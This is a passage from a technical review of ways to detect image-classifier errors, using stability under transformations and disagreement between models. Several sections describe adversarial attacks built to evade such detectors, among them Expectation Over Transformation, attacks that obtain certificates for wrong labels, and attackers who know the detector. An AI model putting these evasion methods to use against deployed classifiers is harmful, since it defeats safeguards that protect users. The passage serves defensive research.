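In 2019, Bahat and colleagues reported even better detection by comparing the network's outputs on each image and its mirror image. They altered the images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the AUROC on ImageNet was close to 1. When they set the attack to produce more confident errors, the images changed only slightly more. Detection by confidence or Monte Carlo dropout became much worse, but detection by mirroring remained nearly perfect. In another comparison, where the attacker accepted any wrong class, a flip, a small zoom and a gamma correction each gave AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.976.

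These results are much better than those for ordinary errors, where the same divergence barely improved on confidence. In Bahat and colleagues' histograms, the divergence under a flip separates attacked images fairly well from both natural errors and correct predictions.

More recent studies mostly confirm that ordinary attacks are fragile, although none repeats the 2019 experiment exactly. Li and colleagues slid a dark square across clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and averaged the entropy of the network's output over all positions. The average was clearly higher for attacked images than for clean ones under nine kinds of attack. A detector using this score was right more than 62% of the time in most cases and 96.5% at best. Average entropy measures how uncertain the outputs are, not how much they vary, so the result is only indirect evidence of instability.

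In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual transformations with a few learned ones. They adjusted each transformation on clean images until it changed the network's internal features while barely changing the network's output. A score comparing the two changes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.996 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 to 0.98 on ImageNet. The score also uses the uncertainty of the original prediction, so some of its success may not come from stability.

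Flipping does not always detect attacked images with near-perfect accuracy. In tests on networks that detect AI-generated pictures, *RAID* (2025) found that mirroring attacked images changed the attack's success rate by at most 7.9 percentage points at a budget of 16/255, even though the attacker hadn't optimised the changes to survive transformations. That budget is eight times the smallest one in Kalita and Singh's experiment, and the attack targeted several detectors at once, which may favour patterns that still work when mirrored.

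### Images built to be stable and wrong

An attacker can also try to make a misclassification stable under random transformations. The attacker searches for a change that makes the wrong class probable on average over many randomly transformed copies of an image, while keeping the visible difference small. A pattern that works only at one exact position contributes little to this average. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as Expectation Over Transformation.

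In one experiment, researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that each would be classified as a randomly chosen wrong class. They then tested each altered photograph under 1,000 new random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, 96.4% of the transformed copies were classified as the chosen wrong class and 0.9% as the correct one. When the unaltered photographs were transformed, only 70.0% of the copies were classified correctly, so the transformations were substantial.

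The altered photographs may therefore have been more stable than the originals. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because an original that the network always misclassifies the same way lowers the 70% even though it is stable. Still, these transformations would have given a detector little basis for rejecting the altered images.

Athalye and colleagues then applied the method to solid objects. In a computer simulation, they changed the surface patterns of ten objects, targeting 20 wrong classes for each, and viewed the results from random positions. On average, 83.4% of the views were classified as the intended class, though the rate was much lower for some objects. They also printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each.

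| Printed object | Intended wrong class | Came out as that class | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled prints without the altered pattern correctly in every photograph. It almost always misclassified the altered baseball, but the predicted class varied so much between photographs that a variance-based detector would probably have flagged it. Predictions for the altered turtle varied considerably less. The classifier did not give either object the same wrong class in every photograph, so neither meets the strict definition of a stable error for the full set of views.

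An attacker generally has to change an image more to keep it misclassified under a wider range of transformations. For example, Athalye and colleagues note that an image needs a smaller change to stay misclassified under rotations of up to 30° than under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Solid objects also generally need larger changes than flat pictures do. A defender can therefore make the attack more visible by testing more kinds of transformation, but some of these will also make correct predictions wrong.

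### Certificates for wrong labels

A robustness certificate doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Randomized smoothing certifies a larger radius when the classifier assigns the same class to more of an image's noisy copies, so an attacker gets a large radius for a wrong class by making the classifier assign that class to nearly all of them.

*Breaking certified defenses* reports an attack with this aim. Its pixel-by-pixel changes are large enough to exceed the certified radius, but people hardly notice them because they are smooth and resemble natural shading. The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. In one example, the noisy copies of a photograph of a black swan were classified as "hook". The table compares the average certified radius for unaltered and altered images.

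| Images | Noise level | Unaltered images | Altered, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii than the labels of unaltered images at every noise level. The paper claims the same for ImageNet, but its figures support this only at the lowest noise level. To save computing time, the attack targeted only ten of the thousand ImageNet classes, and a full search might have found larger radii.

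The attack also worked on another kind of certificate, computed by tracking, layer by layer, how far a small change in the pixels could move the network's output. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks built to resist changes of 8/255, an average of 33% of the altered images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28% of the unaltered images received a correct label with one.

None of these certificates is false, because the original photograph, with its correct label, lies outside the certified distance.

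In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that certificates cannot distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary has a certified radius close to zero, which might arouse suspicion, but an attacker can move the image further past the boundary to get a normal radius. They also show that published certificates can help an attacker. A certificate on the correct label identifies a region the attacker doesn't need to search, and one on a wrong label shows how far the attacker can move the image back towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Their attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and they recommend keeping certificates secret.

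### Attackers who know the detector

The high detection rates in the 2019 and 2026 experiments were against attackers who didn't know about the stability check. Bahat and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about it, including its threshold, which was set to reject 1% of clean images. These attackers tried to make an ImageNet classifier output a particular wrong class while keeping the divergence between its outputs for the original and transformed images below the threshold.

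When the attacker was unaware of the detector, only 2% of attacked images passed the flip test, with an average distortion of 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the results for informed attackers, first with the basic detector and then after a change to the softmax.

| Transformation | Passed, basic | Distortion, basic | Passed, changed | Distortion, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight zoom | 97% | 1.71 | 55% | 6.84 |
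| Horizontal flip | 100% | 1.64 | 53% | 7.54 |
| Half-pixel shift | 93% | 1.2 | 84% | 4.17 |

In its basic form, the detector was almost useless. The attacker needed about twice as much distortion as before, which was still imperceptible.

The change was to divide all logits by a temperature of about 0.15 before computing the softmax, which multiplies every margin by nearly seven. With two classes, if a flip turns a margin of 1 into −1, the divergence is about 0.46 at the usual temperature of 1 and 8.3 at 0.12, the value used for the flip test. If the flip only reduces the margin from 1 to 0.8, the same drop in temperature lowers the divergence from 0.004 to 0.0006. A low temperature therefore makes the detector respond mainly to whether the leading class changes. Bahat and colleagues similarly explain that at a low temperature the comparison depends on the few highest-ranked classes, which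 are harder for the attacker to keep steady.

With this change, the images that passed were visibly distorted, but more than half of the attacks still passed. The defence was weaker if the attacker accepted any wrong class, because the distortion then averaged only 1.4, which people wouldn't easily notice. Bahat and colleagues consider such attacks less interesting on ImageNet, because the wrong class may be another breed of dog. In a medical dataset with four classes, any wrong class could matter.

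Kalita and Singh also gave their attacker two goals, to make the network predict a wrong class and to keep that prediction steady under the six transformations. A weight controls how much the second goal counts. They ran this experiment on four of the networks.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC, clean or attacked | AUROC, right or wrong among attacked |
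|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

With the strongest pressure for stability at 4/255, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 6%, and the detection AUROC fell to 0.09, well below chance. That AUROC appears to include all attacked images, 94% of which kept their original prediction. The attack had made those predictions more stable than the ones on clean images, so the detector ranked them as safe, and most of them were correct. Even if the detector had caught every successful attack, those images would have contributed only 0.06 to the AUROC. The AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the detector would have accepted the successful attacks.

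The last column shows that wrong predictions on attacked images were less steady than right ones. This comparison favours the detector, because the attack had made the right predictions steadier too. A wrong prediction can be less steady than the right predictions on attacked images and still be as steady as a prediction on a clean image.

Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker using this objective can fool the network or stay stable, but rarely both. They didn't try stronger attacks and don't claim that the check provides security. The middle setting weakens their conclusion, because 70% of the attacks succeeded there and detection was only moderately better than guessing.

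Yun and colleagues combined their stability score with a test of the network's internal features and gave an attacker full knowledge of both. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images and an attack budget of 8/255, the detector and network together resisted only 21% to 23% of attacks. In the rest, the network misclassified an image it had originally got right, and the detector accepted it. Rejecting half of all clean images raised the resistance to between 69% and 75%. When the network had been trained on adversarial images, the system resisted about 93% of attacks at the original threshold, so most of that protection came from the network. Yun and colleagues leave stronger attacks for future work.

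*DRIFT* (2025) describes the same weakness in older defences that transform an image before classifying it. Once the attacker took the transformation into account, accuracy on attacked images fell close to zero. The paper proposes a competing defence, which is a reason to emphasise such failures, but the failures agree with the other results.

### Attacked images and natural stable errors

An image designed to stay misclassified under random transformations can give a detector the same evidence as a natural stable error: one wrong class, high confidence and little variation between copies. Someone who saw only the network's outputs couldn't distinguish an altered photograph that is always classified as "cat" from the misclassified dog photograph.

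The causes are different. Removing the alteration restores an original photograph that the network usually classifies correctly, but the dog photograph has no such original. Correcting for class frequencies fixed many errors on the retinal scans, but it would not fix a turtle classified as "rifle", since Athalye and colleagues chose that class at random.

The two kinds of error also need different transformations. A blur may erase an attacker's fine pattern, but it doesn't change a forest background or an imbalance in the training data. *AEGIS* (2026) makes the related criticism that detectors based on instability are less able to identify manipulations that fit a picture's content, because they don't examine what the picture shows. The smooth shading that produced certificates for wrong labels is a likely example, since it contains little fine detail for a blur to remove.

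Attack success rates can't be used to estimate how common stable errors are in ordinary use. An attacker searches for the rare alteration that works, so a 96% success rate means that images with stable errors exist close to most photographs, even though a camera would almost never produce one by chance. Success at detecting attacks also doesn't imply success at detecting natural errors, because ordinary photographs lack the fragile pattern left by an attack that wasn't designed to withstand random transformations.

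## Comparisons across several models

A detector that only transforms an image can only compare one network's answers with each other. Adding a second network lets it compare answers between networks. If one network labels all eight copies of the dog photograph "cat" and another labels the photograph "dog", at least one of them is wrong, and the detector can flag the image. The detector misses a stable error if both networks make it, so this check is less useful when different networks often make the same mistakes.

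### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right. If two networks are each 95% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 90.5% of images, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore use a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For networks with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, that agreement is

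$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both networks actually get right or both get wrong, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between people, can also measure how much two networks' errors overlap. It is 0 if the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 if the two networks get exactly the same images wrong.

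Suppose networks A and B are both 80% accurate. By chance they would agree in this sense on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, of images. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is 0.20/0.32, or 0.625. For 100 images, that gives the following counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 74 | 6 |
| A wrong | 6 | 14 |

B shares 14 of A's 20 errors. If their errors were unrelated, it would share only 4. For two networks with the same accuracy $p$, the share of one network's errors that the other also gets wrong is

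$$1-(1-\kappa)\,p$$

A detector that flags disagreement between A and B will flag the 6 images that only A misclassifies, along with 6 that A classifies correctly. It will also flag any of A's other 14 errors for which the networks predict different wrong classes. Kappa doesn't distinguish between wrong classes, so it can't be used to count these. In the worst case, the detector accepts all 14 along with the 74 correct predictions, and the error rate among accepted predictions falls only from 20% to 16%.

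Two networks can have a low kappa even when one misclassifies every image that the other does. For example, if the first is 70% accurate and the second is 90% accurate, they are both right or both wrong on 80% of images. The rate expected by chance is 66%, so kappa is only 0.41.

### Different networks, similar mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard convolutional networks with each other and with people. They used ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered image: line drawings, silhouettes, and objects covered with the texture of a different object. On all three kinds of altered image, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. The highest consistency between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect.

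On the images with conflicting textures, kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain. Kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. Geirhos and colleagues noted that networks with such similar errors may make less effective ensembles than one would like, because ensembles benefit when their members' errors are independent.

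Networks also tend to learn images in a similar order. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) compared 27 copies of ResNet-50 with 22 copies of AlexNet, an older network. The orders in which the two architectures learned ImageNet's images had a correlation of 0.87, even though AlexNet's error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, looked for the training choices that make networks get different images wrong. Starting from ResNet-18, they changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, starting weights or order of the training images. Kappa on ImageNet stayed around 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made about as little difference as allowing small random variations in the hardware's calculations. The networks were about 69% accurate, so by the formula above, a kappa of 0.7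 means two of them share about 79% of their errors.

All 13 networks misclassified the same 14.3% of the validation images, about 7,150 of 50,000. If every image had been equally difficult and the networks' errors unrelated, the expected number of images misclassified by all 13 would have been less than one. These images account for nearly half of an average network's errors. Comparing the 13 networks' predictions would reveal an error on one of these images only if the networks chose different wrong classes.

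The pattern also held for 11 models that Meding and colleagues chose for their differences. The models included a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network, a network trained on adversarial images, and CLIP.

| Share of ImageNet validation images | 13 variants of ResNet-18 | 11 very different models |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all models right | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| Models differ | 37.5% | 42.5% |
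| Nearly all models wrong | 14.3% | 11.5% |

For the 13 variants, "nearly all" means every network. For the 11 models, it allows one exception.

Meding and colleagues attribute the agreement to the dataset, which consists largely of images that are either very easy or very hard for every model. When they removed both extremes, many pairs of models had a kappa close to zero. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because they removed the images on which the models agreed. With only two models, the same procedure would have left nothing but disagreements. The remaining images show that similarly accurate networks can make quite different mistakes, but a detector in use also has to deal with the very hard images that were removed.

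People can often tell which images networks consistently misclassify. Volunteers picked the easier image 81% of the time when shown one that networks always classified correctly and one that they always got wrong. Networks therefore appear to share some errors because the images are difficult, for example when the object looks unusual.

Models can also share errors because the labels are wrong. Meding and colleagues used automatically flagged labels and concluded that label errors had only a minor influence. Guo's results suggest a much larger influence, because most of the images that every supervised classifier got wrong were mislabeled. The two studies used different models and criteria, so Guo's finding doesn't apply directly to the 11.5%. But many of the errors shared by very different models are probably label errors, and a detector shouldn't flag those predictions.

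None of these studies tested whether the errors that survive transformations are also the ones that different networks share. The two groups may overlap, because an error that comes from class frequencies or a misleading background in the training data is likely to recur in other networks trained on the same data. An error that comes from one network's random starting weights may be just as stable under a flip, but another network may not make it. Researchers could find out how common each kind is by collecting one network's stable errors and checking what several other networks predict for the same images.

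### Newer models

Networks trained on large collections of web images still make different mistakes from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for such models, reports a kappa of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, while *More Accurate, Less Human* reports an average of 0.489 between pairs of people. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different images. It suggests that a person's second opinion is still useful, since people often recognise images that a model misclassifies.

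Vision-language models generate their answers partly at random, so one can also compare the same model's answers across repeated runs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran each of six models three times on 300 images of a path-following task, where the answer is a sequence of eight colours.

| Model | Same wrong answer when both runs fail | Kappa between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 74% | 0.96 |
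| Sonnet-4.5 | 60% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58% | 0.89 |
| Gemini3-Flash | 57% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.78 |
| Kimi-K3 | 42% | 0.64 |

Two runs of the same model would rarely give the same wrong sequence by chance, because so many sequences are possible, yet they did in 42% to 74% of the cases where both runs failed. Asking the model again would not reveal those errors. In the other cases where both runs failed, the answers differed, so a detector that compared them would flag the image. The task is much harder than naming an object, and the experiment did not transform the images. It also did not compare the models with each other, so it can't show whether a second model would have caught the repeated mistakes.

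### Photographs chosen because a network fails

Different networks can misclassify the same photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified only about 2% of the photographs correctly.

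A disagreement check between these two networks would catch an error here mainly when they chose different wrong classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports a far higher accuracy for CLIP, about 77%. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text instead of ImageNet's labels. Errors that two ImageNet networks share can therefore disappear in a model with very different training, although CLIP also differs from them in size and architecture. Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs for being misclassified, not for being stable, so some of these errors may well change under a flip or a crop.

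### Five heads on one network

Kalita and Singh tested an ensemble that needs little compute by training five separate final layers, or heads, on the features of a frozen convolutional network. In 36 runs on CIFAR-10, the scene photographs and the retinal scans, the ensemble's confidence ranked errors with an average AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single head. The consistency score from six transformations averaged only 0.786, and its AUROC was lower than that of the ensemble's confidence in every run.

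The heads gained so little partly because they all receive the same features. If $h(x)$ is the list of features that the frozen network extracts from image $x$, head $m$ computes its logits as

$$z_m = W_m\,h(x) + b_m$$

where only the weights $W_m$ and the constants $b_m$ differ between heads. If the features of the dog photograph are almost the same as those of a typical cat, any head that recognises typical cats will also answer "cat". Monte Carlo dropout in the final layer has a similar limitation, and in the 2019 comparison dropout ranked errors about as well as plain confidence.

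Training also leaves the heads little room to disagree. With fixed features and the usual logarithmic loss, a linear head's loss has no separate local minima, so heads with different random starting weights all move towards the same solution. Any remaining differences are mostly due to stopping early.

The result is therefore a poor guide to deep ensembles, whose members each learn their own features. Such an ensemble might improve on a single network by much more than 0.003. The improvement is probably still limited, because even networks with different architectures shared most of their errors in Meding and colleagues' experiments.

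### Agreement on the second choice

*Beyond Top-1* compares ten models on ImageNet by their second choices, the classes with the second-highest probability. All ten models had the same second choice on 23% of images, where accuracy was 96.2%. Typical pairs of first and second choices on these images were husky and malamute, and convertible and sports car. Accuracy was 73.8% on the 35% of images where fewer than 40% of the models agreed on a second choice.

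Agreement on the second choice is a fairly good sign that the first is right, but some errors remain even when all ten models agree, about 440 if these percentages refer to all 50,000 validation images. The supplement to *Beyond Top-1* attributes part of the disagreement to architecture: convolutional networks tend to choose alternatives with a similar texture, and transformers tend to choose ones with a similar shape. These figures don't show how often all ten models make the same wrong first choice, an error that a detector based on disagreement would miss.

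*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) proposes a disagreement ratio to distinguish the effect of architecture from ordinary variation. The ratio divides the disagreement between families of models, such as ResNet and EfficientNet, by the disagreement among versions within each family. If the ratio for an image is above 1, most of the disagreement comes from architecture, and an ensemble of several ResNets would miss much of it.

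### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement within an ensemble depends on how its members were trained, not on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge rather than from chance. Many researchers treat this disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Young's basic example has two situations and a hidden coin. All the training data come from situation 0, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In situation 1, the label always matches the coin. More data from situation 0 wouldn't help predict labels in situation 1, but a single example from situation 1 reveals the coin and therefore the other labels there. Waterbirds would pose a similar problem if its training set had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. More photographs of the same kind couldn't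 show whether the bird or the background determines the label, but one labelled photograph of a gull in a forest could.

Members of an ensemble might still disagree about such a gull, but Young proves that in a simplified setting the amount of disagreement depends on their starting weights. If all members fit the training data exactly, the variance of their predictions for a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\|P_N x\|^2$$

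Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights, and $P_N x$ is the part of the input that the training data give no information about. The formula doesn't include the true uncertainty.

The earlier classifier with two input features illustrates this. Its training images lie at (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for the other. Suppose each member of an ensemble computes a weighted sum of the features and learns to output 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Training makes the two weights add up to 1. Because the two features are always equal in the training data, training never changes $d$, the first weight minus the second, so $d$ keeps its random starting value. For the new image at (1, −3), which belongs to the first class, a member's output is $-1 + 2d$. The member classifies the image correctly only if this output is positive, which requires $d > 1/2$.

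| Scale of starting weights | Standard deviation of the output | Share of members that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 12% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 36% |

All three ensembles were trained on the same data and are missing the same information. The first ensemble's predictions agree almost perfectly on the wrong class, while the third's disagree so much that a detector would flag the image. A user who took disagreement as a sign of missing information would reach opposite conclusions about the same image from these two ensembles.

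Young also considers networks that train on many datasets and then make predictions for a new one from examples in their input. If training leads all members of an ensemble to the same best predictor, their disagreement shrinks to zero even though the uncertainty remains. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed the same. The variance formula matched the measured values with a median error of 1.9%.

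The bias–variance argument is that disagreement misses systematic error. Young goes further and argues that disagreement doesn't reliably measure missing knowledge either. However, a deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, and the theorems don't rule out a useful correlation between disagreement and error on real photographs. They do mean that anyone using disagreement as a warning has to test it on labelled images, and again after changing how the members are trained.

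### Training networks to disagree

Some researchers train networks to rely on different features instead of leaving the differences to chance. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train a second network to classify the labelled training images correctly and to disagree with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. For two classes, if the networks give one class probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the additional loss on an unlabelled image is

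$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its probabilities. Suppose the first network relies on the background and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.83 for the gull in the forest. If the second network also gives 0.83, the loss is about 1.27. If it gives 0.20 because it relies on the bird, the loss drops to about 0.36. Training therefore pushes the second network towards a feature that also fits the labelled images but leads to a different answer for the gull.

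This could expose a stable error that both models in an ordinary ensemble would make. It works only if the labelled images contain a second feature that predicts the class and the unlabelled images include cases where the two features conflict, such as gulls in forests. The method couldn't help with a retinal scan too small to show the relevant detail, because there would be no better feature to find.

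Forcing networks to disagree also makes their disagreement harder to interpret. The second network might satisfy the loss by using another misleading feature, or by being wrong on images that the first one classifies correctly. Disagreement alone shows only that the training data support more than one rule, and a person still has to decide which is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several different classifiers and then uses a small amount of extra information, such as a few labels, to choose among them.

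### A parallel in language models

Evidence from language models suggests that a second model can catch errors that repeated runs miss. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included answering questions and translation. They measured how much a model's repeated answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, and how much further they differed from the other models' answers. Among the 5% of answers that varied least between runs, wrong answers differed significantly more from the other models' answers than right answers did. This difference shrank as answers varied more between runs. Combining the two measures also separated wrong answers from right ones better than repeated sampling alone, with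 ten answers per prompt in both cases. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, and image classification usually has one. But image classifiers choose from a fixed list and often learn from the same labelled photographs, so two of them may share a wrong answer more often than two language models, which generate text and therefore have many ways to be wrong.
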